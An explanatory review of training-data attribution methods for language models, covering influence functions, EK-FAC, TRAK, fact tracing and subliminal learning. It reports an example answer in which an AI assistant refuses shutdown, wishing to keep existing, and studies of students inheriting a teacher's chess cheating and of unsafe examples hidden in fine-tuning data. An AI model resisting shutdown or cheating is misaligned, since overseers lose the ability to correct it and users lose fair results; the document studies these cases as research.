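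Researchers usually replace the Hessian H with G + λI to make sure it can be inverted. G, the Gauss-Newton matrix, is computed as if the model's outputs changed linearly with the weights, and for common losses it has no negative curvature. The damping term λI adds a small, constant positive curvature in every direction, so the sum always has an inverse. But G is as large as H, so researchers need further shortcuts.

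The simplest approximation is gradient similarity, which drops the matrix and multiplies the two gradients directly (a dot product) or compares only their directions (cosine similarity). Dropping the matrix changes nothing in the example of the mean, because the Hessian there is 1, but in a neural network it discards all information about how strongly the other examples resist a change.

EK-FAC keeps much of that information. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) applied it to language models, and Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, describe how it works:

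1. It treats each layer of the network separately, ignoring interactions between layers.
2. Within a layer, each gradient is a product of the values entering the layer and the gradients at its output. EK-FAC assumes that these two vary independently, so one huge matrix splits into two small ones. For a layer with 4,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs, two matrices of 16 million entries replace one of 256 trillion.
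3. It finds the main directions in which the two small matrices vary, measures how much the actual gradients vary along each combined direction, and corrects the approximation accordingly.

A method called TRAK instead compresses the gradients by random projection, multiplying each one by a random matrix in a way that roughly preserves the dot products between them. In one experiment, this reduced each gradient of a language model with 300 million weights to 4,000 numbers. The curvature matrix for the compressed gradients is then small enough to invert. *A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) notes that random projection also loses some of the curvature, and that the standard mathematical justification doesn't cover this loss.

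Even when the inverse takes little compute, influence functions require a gradient for every training document. To avoid computing them all, researchers sometimes first select candidates by their word overlap with the query, but they may then never score influential documents that share few words with it.

### Following a training run or repeating it

Other methods are based on how the weights changed during training. TracIn uses copies of the model saved along the way. For each copy, it multiplies the learning rate (the size of the training steps) by the dot product of the gradients of the training example's loss and the query loss, then adds up the results. This estimates how much the steps on a training example lowered the query loss, but not whether later training undid the effect.

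A related method, SGD-influence, does follow the later steps. If the model trained on *z* at step *s*, and training ended at step *T*, the estimated rise in query loss from skipping *z* at that step is

η*ₛ* · ∇L(*q*, θ*_T*)ᵀ · [product of (I − η*ₜ*H*ₜ*) over the later steps *t*] · ∇L(*z*, θ*ₛ*),

where η is the learning rate. Each factor in the brackets describes how one later step shrinks or redirects the original change. In the example of the mean, with a learning rate of 0.1, every later step shrinks it by 10%, so after 20 steps only 12% remains. SOURCE combines this step-by-step approach with the influence-function formula, in order to handle unfinished training and training in several stages.

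Datamodels measure the effects of retraining directly. Researchers train many models on random subsets of the data, then fit a linear model that predicts an output based on which examples were included. ContextCite does the same with sentences in a prompt, but each run takes only seconds because the language model isn't retrained. MAGIC, which Andrew Ilyas and Logan Engstrom published in 2025, avoids most of the approximations by differentiating through the whole training run while holding the order of the data and other random choices fixed.

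To compare such methods, researchers often use the linear datamodeling score. They choose random subsets S₁, …, S*ₘ* of the training data, train a model on each, and record the actual output *f*(S*ⱼ*), such as the query loss. The predicted output *g*(S*ⱼ*) is the sum of the method's scores for the examples in S*ⱼ*. The linear datamodeling score is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual outputs,

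LDS = rank correlation of [*g*(S₁), …, *g*(S*ₘ*)] with [*f*(S₁), …, *f*(S*ₘ*)].

A score of 1 means that the method ranks the subsets perfectly, but it can get the sizes of the effects wrong. If we train the mean model on each pair from 1, 2 and 6, the influence estimates get a perfect score, even though the estimate for the 6 is less than half the true value. Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) note in *DATE-LM* that the test still requires hundreds of training runs, which rules it out for large models.

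### Why the estimate can miss the effect of retraining

*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) gave the first thorough account of the errors in influence estimates for neural networks. It compared the estimates with the results of retraining from scratch without an example, the results of continuing to train the finished model without it, and a quantity it calls the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF).

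The PBRF describes the weights that minimise

(1/*n*) · [sum of D*ᵢ*(new prediction, current prediction)] − εL(*z*, θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θ*ₛ*‖²,

where θ*ₛ* are the weights at the end of training, whether or not training had reached a lowest point. D*ᵢ* measures how far the model's prediction on training example *i* has moved. With the squared loss used above, it is half the squared difference. The formula therefore asks for a higher loss on *z* while keeping the model's other predictions, and its weights, close to what they were.

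The table shows how well the influence estimates correlated with each quantity for five networks that classify handwritten digits.

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Continued training | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

Bae and colleagues deleted only 20 examples, one at a time, for each network, so the individual correlations with retraining are imprecise. The rank correlations with the PBRF were also lower for some networks, such as 0.52 for LeNet. But the difference between the correlations with the PBRF and those with retraining is large, and it explains much of the confusion about whether influence functions work, because they can estimate the PBRF well while being useless for estimating the effect of retraining.

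Three differences between the PBRF and retraining account for most of the gap:

- A neural network has many good solutions, and retraining from scratch may find a different one.
- Damping keeps the weights close to their current values, while retraining doesn't.
- If training stopped early, continuing it without the example also changes the weights simply because the model trains for longer.

In a small language model, the last of these mattered most. The errors from the straight-line approximation and from inverting the matrix were much smaller.

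Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions accurately estimate something other than the effect of retraining. They regard the effect of extra training as a nuisance, so they consider the influence estimate arguably more useful than retraining in this respect. *Steering by Influence* (2026) similarly treats the damped formula as exact for the PBRF rather than approximate for retraining. This is a fair defence of the mathematics. But whether a model would have given an answer if it had never seen a document is a question about a different training run, and the PBRF describes the finished model after a small adjustment that makes it fit the document worse.

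Deng and colleagues (2025) consider it unclear whether the scores still approximate the effect of deletion once researchers add compression and the other shortcuts. They also describe a problem that would affect even a perfect formula. Two training runs on identical data produce different models because of random starting weights, a random order of examples and small rounding differences. The effect of one document may be much smaller than this variation, in which case comparing a single run with the document to a single run without it shows mostly noise. Averaging over several models helps but multiplies the computation required.

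Estimating the effect of a group of examples introduces further errors, as with the 100 copies of the 6. When Bae and colleagues removed a larger share of the training data, the error from the straight-line approximation rose sharply. Koh and Liang had already called it an open question how to estimate the effect of a group as large as all the patients from one hospital. This matters for a fact that appears in thousands of documents, because we often most want to know what the model would do without any of them.

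### Predicting the effect of a single step

The most favourable test repeats the same training run but leaves one example out of one step, so random differences between runs hardly matter. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, used this test and found that existing methods made a large error because they assumed plain gradient descent, in which each step is proportional to the current gradient. Developers almost always train modern models with AdamW, which also uses gradients from earlier steps and adjusts the step size separately for each weight.

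Deng and colleagues derived a version of SGD-influence for AdamW. The table gives the rank correlation between estimated and actual effects at the highest and lowest learning rates they report.

| Model | Learning rate | Assuming plain gradient descent | Following AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small image classifier | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| Small image classifier | 0.00001 | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| GPT-2 | 0.0001 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
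| GPT-2 | 0.00001 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 0.000006 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 0.0000005 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

The correction always helped, but the estimates were good only when the learning rate was low. The straight-line approximation adds a small error at each training step. These errors are bigger when the steps are larger, and more of them accumulate when more of the run remains. The estimates are therefore least reliable for examples the model saw early in training. A correlation of 0.28 in such a controlled setting suggests that estimates may be even less reliable in less controlled ones.

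### Finding the documents that taught a fact

Researchers know which documents could have taught a model an invented fact. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B on documents about made-up functions, each of which always returns the same value, and made-up rules for sorting objects. They then asked the model about these facts in a format that the documents didn't use. For each fact, they measured what share of the *N* documents that taught it were among the *N* highest-scoring documents.

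With one document per function, TRAK found about 90% and EK-FAC 70%. With 50 documents per function, TRAK fell to less than 10% and EK-FAC to 45%. TRAK found almost nothing once the data also included irrelevant documents in the same format as the questions. All the gradient-based methods did poorly on the sorting rules. BM25, the search-engine score based on shared words, did well throughout, helped by the distinctive names in the invented facts.

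Yu and colleagues traced much of the problem to the loss. If the model gives a word the probability *p*, the word's gradient under the usual loss contains the factor 1 − *p*. Once the model has learned a fact, *p* is close to 1 for the word that states it, so that word contributes almost nothing to the document's score and less relevant words dominate the average. The researchers switched to a loss without this factor and counted only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. In one setting with 50 documents per fact and irrelevant documents mixed in, this raised the share of relevant documents that simple gradient similarity found from 1% to 100%.

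Finding the documents that state a fact isn't quite the same as measuring their influence. If a model could only have learned a fact from 50 documents, a low score for each could be an accurate estimate of its individual effect, because the other 49 could still teach the model the fact. But a method that misses most of the 50 would mislead anyone looking for the fact's source.

The researchers therefore also ran a retraining test on a separate set of real facts. They deleted the highest-ranked documents, retrained the model and measured how much its factual accuracy fell. When they deleted the most documents, changing the loss increased the drop from 8% to 40% for TRAK. With both changes, the drop increased from 7% to 23% for gradient similarity and from 30% to 46% for EK-FAC. This is much better evidence because it shows that the documents affected what the model could answer, but it establishes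 only their effect as a set, not the effect of each document.

Jiao and colleagues replaced names in the training documents with related but false ones, such as Google for Microsoft, to make the search harder for methods that rely on shared words. They then measured what share of the relevant documents appeared in the top 50. For Pythia-1b, a model with 1 billion weights, BM25 found 31%, EK-FAC 47% and the best gradient method, LESS, 50%. For Llama 3.1-8B, the best gradient method found 62.6%, while comparing the model's internal representations of the texts, which requires no gradients, found 62.5%. Gradients therefore no longer had any real advantage over similarity in the largest model tested.

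### Deleting, upweighting and rewriting

In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether scores predict a change in behaviour. They studied four open models, from OLMo2-1B to OLMo2-7B, and mainly looked at whether a model declines to answer questions that have no known answer or rest on a false premise. They scored the examples used for fine-tuning, a later stage of training on instructions and responses. They selected the 2.5% with the highest scores, which should strengthen this behaviour, and the 2.5% with the lowest, which should weaken it.

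Next, they retrained each model after deleting the selected examples or doubling their emphasis. An influence function is supposed to predict the effects of these changes, but the effects were weak, unstable and sometimes in the wrong direction. Other amounts of emphasis didn't produce a consistent pattern either.

Replacing the responses in the same examples worked much better. The models declined to answer more often when the new responses were refusals, and less often when they were answers. These effects were generally larger than those of the same changes to randomly chosen examples.

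The researchers repeated the experiment with refusals of harmful requests, using OLMo2-7B. The table gives its score on HarmBench, one of ten benchmarks they used, where a higher score means a safer model. The model trained on the unmodified data scored 0.841.

| Change to the training data | Examples predicted to strengthen refusal | Examples predicted to weaken refusal | Random examples |
|---|---|---|---|
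| Double their emphasis | 0.816 | 0.863 | 0.853 |
| Delete them | 0.825 | 0.825 | 0.806 |
| Rewrite them as refusals | 0.859 | 0.838 | 0.844 |
| Rewrite them to comply | 0.416 | 0.584 | 0.631 |

In the first row, both predictions fail. Emphasizing the examples that should have strengthened refusal lowered the score, and emphasizing the others raised it. Rewriting randomly chosen examples to comply had a large effect, but rewriting those with the highest scores had a much larger one. The choice of examples mattered less on another benchmark, where rewriting the highest-scoring examples to comply lowered the score from 0.792 to 0.334 and rewriting random ones lowered it to 0.346.

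Rewriting an example changes its gradient, so the success of rewriting doesn't confirm the original estimates. Luo and colleagues say this, and suggest that the scores identify examples where a different response would matter. Many examples at both ends of the ranking involved questions without an answer. The scores may therefore be good at finding relevant examples but poor at predicting how training on the original responses affects the model.

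### Useful without being exact

Someone who wants to choose or repair training data doesn't need exact scores. Koh and Liang deliberately mislabelled 10% of the emails in a spam dataset, and found the errors faster by checking emails in order of their influence on the model than by checking those with the highest loss first or checking at random. For this, the wrong labels only had to rank near the top. Bae and colleagues make the same argument for using the PBRF.

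In another experiment, Koh and Liang used the scores to help explain a model's mistake. They removed 20 of the 24 children under ten from data on about 20,000 diabetic patients, then trained a model to predict which patients would return to hospital. Three of the four remaining children had returned, and the model wrongly classified many children in the test data. For one such error, each of the four children had 30 to 40 times as much influence as the next most influential patient. Inspecting the model's weights did not reveal the problem, because 14 of the 127 patient characteristics had a larger weight than being a child.

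But a useful method may be no better than a simpler one. Jiao and colleagues used several methods to choose fine-tuning data for Llama 3 8B, then tested the resulting models on general knowledge (MMLU), school mathematics (GSM8K) and difficult reasoning tasks (BBH).

| Selection method | MMLU | GSM8K | BBH | Relative computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random (average of three) | 60.2 | 59.6 | 65.6 | 1× |
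| Gradient similarity | 58.4 | 57.8 | 65.5 | 11× |
| LESS | 60.0 | 59.5 | 64.2 | 11× |
| Similarity of internal representations | 61.2 | 59.2 | 65.9 | 6× |
| Weighted version of the same | 62.4 | 59.6 | 66.9 | 6× |

Neither gradient method beat random selection on any of the three tests. All methods did slightly better than random selection at choosing data for an earlier stage of training, but a simple classifier of educational value was among the best.

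The researchers also hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 ordinary conversations. LESS ranked them fairly well for Llama 3.1-8B, scoring 0.63 on a scale where 1 is perfect. When the ordinary data also included safe refusals of harmful requests, the score fell to 0.37 because LESS confused the refusals with the unsafe examples. The score of the safety classifier WildGuard barely changed, from 0.83 to 0.82. Even so, models became safer when they were retrained without the 30 examples that LESS ranked highest.

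The defence therefore holds for some tasks and should be tested for each. It doesn't apply to explaining an individual answer, because a user who is shown one document as the reason for an answer needs that document's score to be right, whereas a developer who deletes 30 examples can tolerate a few mistakes.

### What an exact score leaves out

Koh and Liang say in their introduction that earlier research mostly asked how a fixed model arrives at its predictions, while they ask where the model came from. If unlimited computation made every score exact, the scores would explain where the model came from in terms of individual training examples. That can be the explanation someone wants, as with the four children.

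Even exact influence scores would not describe the computation that produces an answer. Consider two programs that learn from the numbers 1, 2 and 6. One calculates the mean during training and stores only the result. The other stores all three numbers and calculates their mean each time it is asked. Deleting any of the numbers from the training data changes both programs' outputs by the same amount. Without the 6, for example, both output 1.5 instead of 3. Their exact influence scores are therefore identical, although one program looks up its answer and the other calculates it.

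The same problem arises with the sum 36 + 59. Even if retraining proved that a model could answer it only because a certain worksheet was in its training data, the score wouldn't show whether the model had memorised the answer or learned how to add from the worksheet.

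## What the most influential training documents contain

The training documents with the highest influence scores for an answer often don't state that answer, though someone tracing its sources would probably expect them to. Some share a few words or a theme with the answer, some demonstrate a method, and some have no visible connection to it. Either the scores are wrong about these documents, or language models learn a good deal from text that doesn't contain what they later write.

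### From shared words to shared themes

In 2023, *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* compared the most influential training passages for models of different sizes. In one test answer, an AI assistant refused to be shut down and wrote that it "would prefer to continue existing and learning". For a model with 810 million weights, the top 20 passages shared short phrases with this answer but were otherwise largely unrelated to it. One was an article about Israeli politics that contained the words "it has no right to continue existing".

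For a model with 52 billion weights, the most influential passages included a scene from a science-fiction novel in which a spaceship's computer wants its crew to stay, and a story about a man nearly dying of thirst in a desert. These passages share few words with the model's answer but are about wanting to go on living. The researchers found a similar shift towards abstract resemblance in mathematics, programming and texts in other languages.

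A passage had a significant influence only if phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the answer. A text that mentions Berlin first and Germany afterwards should therefore do little to help a model complete "The capital of Germany is".

The researchers could search only a fraction of the training data, and they checked their scores against the proximal Bregman response function rather than by retraining the model. The passages about survival may have shaped the assistant's answer, but because of these limits the experiment doesn't establish that they did.

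*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and Bae, 2024) compares the training documents that influence answers to factual questions with those that influence answers to three kinds of simple mathematical problem, using models with 7 and 35 billion weights. The influential documents were mostly different for each factual question. For the mathematical problems, a document that influenced one answer often had a similar influence on answers to other problems of the same kind. Many of the most influential documents demonstrated a procedure, using formulae or code. Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models solve such problems by applying a general strategy learned from documents containing similar reasoning, rather than by retrieving the answers.

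This is plausible, since a worked example can teach a method without containing the answer to the next problem. It is harder to explain why documents that state a fact often rank low for a question about that fact. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) point out in *Under the Influence* that such documents reached the top 500 for only 30% to 55% of Ruis and colleagues' factual questions.

### Supporting passages and influential ones

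Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, studied this mismatch by searching all the training data rather than just a sample. They trained a model with 8 billion weights on 160 billion tokens of web text, divided into 365 million passages. Their method, TrackStar, gives a passage a high score if its gradient points in the same direction as the answer's, after corrections that reduce the effect of outliers and of features common to all the questions. They applied it to 5,415 facts, each a prompt and its correct answer, such as "Carleton College is located in the following country:" and "USA".

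They measured support by the mean reciprocal rank. If *r*ᵢ is the position of the highest-ranked passage that supports fact *i*, then for *N* facts

MRR = (1/*N*) · (1/*r*₁ + 1/*r*₂ + … + 1/*r*_N).

If a supporting passage comes first for one fact and fourth for another, the score is (1 + ¼)/2 = 0.625, out of a maximum of 1.

The tail-patch method measures a passage's influence by training the finished model for one more step on that passage and recording how much the probability of the correct answer changes. The changes were averaged over the ten highest-ranked passages for each fact.

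The table compares TrackStar with BM25, which searches by keyword, and Gecko, which compares embeddings. In one test, the methods searched 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences, and the researchers knew which ones stated each fact. In the other, the methods searched all the passages in the model's training data, and another language model judged whether the retrieved passages supported each fact.

| Passages chosen by | Wikipedia: MRR | Wikipedia: rise in probability (points) | Training data: MRR | Training data: rise in probability (points) |
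|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.592 | 0.41 | 0.687 | 0.83 |
| Gecko | 0.620 | 0.31 | 0.636 | 0.54 |
| TrackStar | 0.365 | 0.90 | 0.338 | 2.11 |
| Known supporting sentences | – | 0.52 | – | – |

BM25 was much better at finding passages that state the fact, but TrackStar's passages raised the answer's probability more than twice as much. Sentences known to state the fact raised it by only 0.52 points, so even a perfect search for supporting passages would have found less influential ones than TrackStar did. The gap didn't shrink when Chang and colleagues used only the top passage for each fact. TrackStar's top passage raised the probability by 1.90 points, compared with 0.89 for a known supporting sentence.

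Names help BM25 here, as they did in the tests by Yu and colleagues, because a sentence that states a fact nearly always contains the names in the question.

Chang and colleagues also compared models with 154 million, 1 billion and 8 billion weights. TrackStar ranked supporting passages higher as the models grew and as their training progressed. This suggests that more capable models learn facts more from text that states them. But the two measures still differed in the largest model, which produced the gap between 0.52 and 0.90 points.

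### What one more training step measures

Chang and colleagues used the tail-patch because retraining a model of this size without a given passage is impractical. The tail-patch instead trains the finished model on that passage for another step. If the model has already learned a fact thoroughly from one sentence, another step on that sentence will change little, so the test will understate the sentence's influence.

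The results show some of this effect. Known supporting sentences raised the probability by 1.10 points for facts the model got wrong, but by only 0.32 points for facts it already got right. TrackStar's passages raised it more in both cases, by 1.42 and 0.69 points, so the effect doesn't explain the whole gap.

The comparison also favours gradient-based methods. A step of training on a passage moves the weights roughly in the direction given by the passage's gradient, and TrackStar selects passages by that direction. It should therefore be good at predicting the effect of a single step, whether or not it can predict what the model would be like if trained without the passage.

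Finally, the tail-patch test doesn't penalise side effects. A passage that made the model more likely to answer "Germany" to every question about countries would score well on facts where "Germany" is correct. TrackStar's corrections work against such passages, but the test would not detect them.

### Passages that support a guess

For facts of moderate frequency, nearly 40% of the ten training passages TrackStar ranked highest stated the fact. Another 40% at least partly matched one of the two names in the fact. Some of these partial matches make sense if the model was guessing.

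In one case, the model correctly answered Addis Ababa when asked which city Alemayehu Shumye died in. The most influential passage was a biography of Alemayehu G. Mariam, a professor who has written about Ethiopian politics, and the next was a reader's comment on a song by Alemayehu Eshete with "Addis Ababa" in its title. Neither mentions Shumye. Chang and colleagues suggest that in such cases the model lacks information about the person and guesses from the association between names and places. If so, these passages explain the answer better than an obituary of Shumye would, even though only the obituary would be evidence that the answer is correct.

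Other passages may have taught the model what kind of answer to give. When the question was whom Disneyland is named after, the top passage began "Gerlaw City is named after Robert Gerlaw". When it was the native language of Carel Steven Adama van Scheltema, which is Dutch, the top passage was a genealogical entry that gives his birthplace as Amsterdam.

The researchers also looked for passages behind 1,592 answers that the dataset counted as wrong. For 28.5% of them, they found a passage that supported the model's answer, often because that answer was also correct. For example, the model wrote that Ricky Gervais works as an actor, while the dataset expected "comedian". But most of the passages matched only part of the question or answer, which again suggests that the model was guessing.

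Some results look like errors. The top passage for a question about where Cadillac was founded was an announcement for a podcast about comics and films. When the model incorrectly answered that the word "Présent" is English, TrackStar gave a high rank to a passage that mostly repeated the sentence "Sorry, this entry is only available in English" with various languages. Chang and colleagues suspect that such passages score well because the method adds up gradients over the whole text, so many weakly relevant sentences can outweigh one that matters. But a text that repeats "English" so often might also make a model more likely to give that answer, and reading the passage isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

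### Removing a property from the training data

Sindlinger and colleagues trained smaller models, on up to 5.6 billion tokens, so that they could check the scores by retraining. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Find all the training sentences with a certain property, such as a grammatical construction or a fact.
2. Train one model on all the data and another without those sentences.
3. Keep only the test questions that the full model gets right and the other model gets wrong.
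4. For these questions, check how many of the ten highest-scoring training sentences have the property.

To isolate the property, the researchers scored each training sentence by its influence on a correct test sentence minus its influence on an incorrect one. The table gives the highest share of relevant sentences that any of three influence methods achieved.

| Property | Correct and incorrect example | Share of the top ten |
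|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there are" | There are few cars / There are all cars | 86% |
| Word order in questions | Which girls ran? / Which ran girls? | up to 51% |
| Words that require a negation | I'm not playing anymore / I'm playing anymore | up to 51% |
| Reflexive pronouns | The boy hurt himself / The boy hurt herself | 30% |
| Facts, mixed corpus | | 35% |
| Facts, Wikipedia | | 26% |

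BM25 scored 100% on reflexive pronouns, where the two test sentences differ in a single informative word. It matched the best influence method on questions and did worse on the rest.

Many of the other top sentences were still relevant to the grammar. For instance, "The boy hurt his knee" has no reflexive pronoun, but "his" must agree with "boy", as a reflexive would.

The facts were harder to remove. For each fact the full model had learned, the researchers deleted every sentence that named both parts of it, such as Warsaw and Poland. They also deleted sentences that named only one part, unless that name was very common. Accuracy fell only from 20.5% to 17.3% for the Wikipedia model and from 18.8% to 15.1% for the mixed-corpus model. By comparison, removing the relevant sentences lowered accuracy on words that require a negation from 86% to 54%.

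The net change for facts was small because larger losses and gains partly cancelled out. Judging by the figures, the full Wikipedia model got about 660 of the 3,221 facts right. The retrained model got 261 of these wrong, but it got about 160 others right that the full model had missed. Sindlinger and colleagues think removing a name can eliminate a competing wrong answer. Without "Warsaw", for example, the model may answer "Prague" for the Czech capital. Some answers probably also changed by chance, since the researchers trained each model only once.

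The models still answered correctly on about 400 facts after the sentences most likely to have taught them were deleted. The filter may have missed some sentences with unusual spellings, but the models could also have inferred an answer from related facts or guessed a common one. If they inferred or guessed, a search for sentences that state the answer would not find what led them to it.

Other kinds of sentence often had high influence scores too. Among the top ten for the Wikipedia model, 66% named only one part of the fact and 19% named both. This makes some sense, because sentences with one name are far more common and can teach a model which answers are likely in general. The criterion behind the 26% in the table may also be too strict. It counts only sentences that name both parts, but the researchers had also removed some sentences with a single name, which may have contributed to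 the forgetting.

However, at least part of the pattern is an artefact. Of these top-ten sentences, 22% had no finite verb, for example "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute this to how they normalised the gradients, which gives a single name a lot of weight in a very short text.

### Learning grammar from other constructions

Sindlinger and colleagues removed sentences they had chosen in advance. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, instead removed sentences selected by influence functions, a more direct test of whether the odd ones matter. They trained five small models on 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences and studied 15 grammatical phenomena. For each phenomenon, they ranked all the sentences by influence, set aside those that contained it (direct evidence), and took the 60,000 highest-ranked of the rest, which they call indirect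 evidence. They then retrained the models without these 60,000 sentences.

Removing the indirect evidence for a phenomenon lowered accuracy on it more than removing 60,000 random sentences of similar length and word frequency. This held for all 15 phenomena and all five models, with an extra loss of 3 to 44 percentage points and a median of about 12. Removing sentences selected by BM25 lowered accuracy less than removing the indirect evidence did. Accuracy on a phenomenon fell by a median of 11.4 points without its own indirect evidence, but by only 0.3 points without another phenomenon's.

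The sentences that served as indirect evidence tended to share part of the structure of the grammatical phenomenon being tested. One test measures whether a model prefers "A lot of patients who can sell some couch didn't investigate themselves" to the same sentence with "itself". The indirect evidence for it includes "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves", which has a reflexive pronoun but lacks the relative clause that makes the test sentence difficult.

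Some of the evidence classed as "indirect" still demonstrates the rule being tested. For agreement between words like "this" and the following noun, the filter removed the construction only when the noun was on the test's word list. The phrase "those products" therefore counted as indirect evidence because "products" was not on the list.

For five phenomena, the researchers could also remove 60,000 sentences of direct evidence, and this did less damage than removing the indirect evidence. But they chose these sentences at random and left the rest of the direct evidence in the data, so the models could still learn from it. Accuracy also tended to fall most for phenomena that the original models had barely learned, where a shift in a superficial preference might be enough to change the result.

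Even so, the experiment is strong evidence that models learn from sentences that don't contain what the test requires. This evidence is for 60,000 sentences as a group, and many of them may have contributed nothing, so it remains uncertain whether a high score for a single sentence means the model learned from it.

### A preference hidden in numbers

Indirect evidence at least resembles what the model learns from it. In subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues first reported in 2025, there is no resemblance that a reader could see. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the experiment step by step:

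1. A system prompt tells a model, called the teacher, that it loves a certain animal.
2. The teacher continues lists of numbers such as "378, 232, 489, 550".
3. Software discards every continuation that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. Another copy of the original model, called the student, trains on 10,000 of the remaining lists. It never receives the teacher's system prompt.
5. The researchers ask the student about its favourite animal.

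The student often names the teacher's animal. In one experiment by Nief and colleagues, the share of answers mentioning wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4%.

The researchers know exactly where the new preference came from, because they made the training data and changed nothing else. But someone could read all 10,000 lists without finding a reason for the student to prefer wolves. Searching the lists for related text, by wording or by meaning, would also find nothing.

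Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, showed that more than preferences can pass from teacher to student. They altered a teacher's internal values so that it cheated in a chess game it could not win fairly. Students trained on its number lists tried to cheat in 58% of games, compared with at most 7% for students trained on numbers from an unaltered teacher or one altered at random. In another experiment, a teacher had learned to count letters. Training on its answers to unrelated instructions raised a student's letter-counting accuracy from 27% to 60%, compared with 95% for the teacher.

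It is not entirely clear what a student learns in the animal experiments. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that the teachers in such studies always like the animal. A student that names wolves may have acquired the teacher's preference, or may only have become more likely to mention wolves.

### Why imitation passes on the trait

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem about a simplified case, and *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) and *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) both outline it. In this case, the teacher and the student start with the same weights. One small training step on the trait changes the teacher's weights by Δ and its outputs on number prompts by approximately JΔ, where J is a table of how fast each output changes with each weight.

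The student now takes one small step to bring its own outputs closer to the teacher's. With squared error and a step size of η, the change in its weights is

δ = ηJᵀJΔ.

To see whether this takes the student towards the teacher or away from it, we multiply the two changes:

Δ · δ = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0.

The result can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the prompts are about. Δ is the direction that strengthened the trait in the teacher, so the student's step strengthens it too, unless the trait has no effect on the numbers.

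A model with two weights, *a* and *b*, illustrates why the starting point matters. Suppose both weights start at 0, the model's preference for owls equals *a*, and its output on number prompts equals *a* + *b*. Training on owls raises the teacher's *a* to 1, so its number output becomes 1. The student is trained only to output 1. Gradient descent raises both of its weights equally until they reach 0.5, so the student acquires half of the teacher's preference for owls.

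In a neural network, the effect of one weight depends on all the others, so a student with different starting weights might produce its numbers differently. If its output were *b* − *a*, the same training would end with *b* at 0.5 and *a* at −0.5, and the student would like owls less. This fits the observation that traits pass between copies of the same model but usually not between different models. However, *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites recent work in which a trait passed between different models when the prompts covered a broad range of subjects.

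The theorem guarantees only the direction of a single small step. Real training takes many steps, and the proof no longer applies to the student's weights after the first one. In most of the animal experiments, the teacher's weights also don't change, because its preference comes from a system prompt.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for that case in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. They found that the system prompt acts much like adding one fixed list of numbers, a steering vector, to the teacher's internal values, and that the student learns to add a similar vector. When they removed this vector from the teacher while it wrote the number lists, nearly all of the effect on the student disappeared. The explanation for the student's preference therefore comes from inside the two models, since it isn't apparent from the number lists.

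Nief and colleagues found subliminal learning to be fragile. It appeared when they used LoRA, a method that trains a small set of additional weights, but disappeared when they trained all of the model's weights. When they removed the system prompt that the student had seen during training, the 50.4% for wolves fell to 12.9%. Subliminal learning thus shows that a document can cause an answer that has no visible connection to it, but it gives little reason to think that this explains most of the odd documents in influence rankings.

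### Noise and learning

Influence scores don't depend on what a document appears to be about, so they might find the responsible number lists that a reader can't identify. Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, using three models and three animals for each. They scored the training data, trained new students on either the highest-scoring or the lowest-scoring tenth, and compared how often these students named the animal.

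In one of the best cases, a Qwen model with a teacher that liked dogs, training on the tenth of tokens with the highest EK-FAC scores produced the whole effect. With elephants, the scores separated the data less clearly. When Weckbecker and colleagues ranked whole lists instead of tokens, the scores were almost useless for an OLMo model, except with dogs. Simple gradient similarity had no significant effect in more than a third of settings. They found no consistent explanation for these differences.

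For single tokens, a more reliable guide was the few positions where teachers with different favourite animals would write different numbers. But finding them requires the other teachers, which someone investigating an unexplained behaviour wouldn't normally have.

These results make it hard to dismiss either explanation of the odd documents. The scores are noisy, even in an experiment where the cause is certain to be in the data. Luo and colleagues also cite several studies in which the scores corresponded only weakly to the effects of removing or reweighting examples. But Dai and colleagues' retraining shows that noise isn't the full explanation, as does the finding that Sindlinger and colleagues' models retained facts after the sentences stating them were removed.

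Counting the supporting documents that an influence method finds is therefore not enough to judge it. By that measure, BM25 beats TrackStar, and a method that correctly identified the number lists that gave a model its love of wolves would score zero. But a strange document near the top of a ranking does not necessarily reveal anything important about the model. The podcast announcement that ranked first for Cadillac is probably an error, and only an experiment that changes the training data could show otherwise.

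## Explaining an output by the model's internal computation

Researchers can rarely retrain a large model to find out where an answer came from, but they can test a mechanistic explanation of the answer by altering the model's internal values while it runs. If the model reaches its answer through an intermediate result, changing that result should change the answer in a predictable way.

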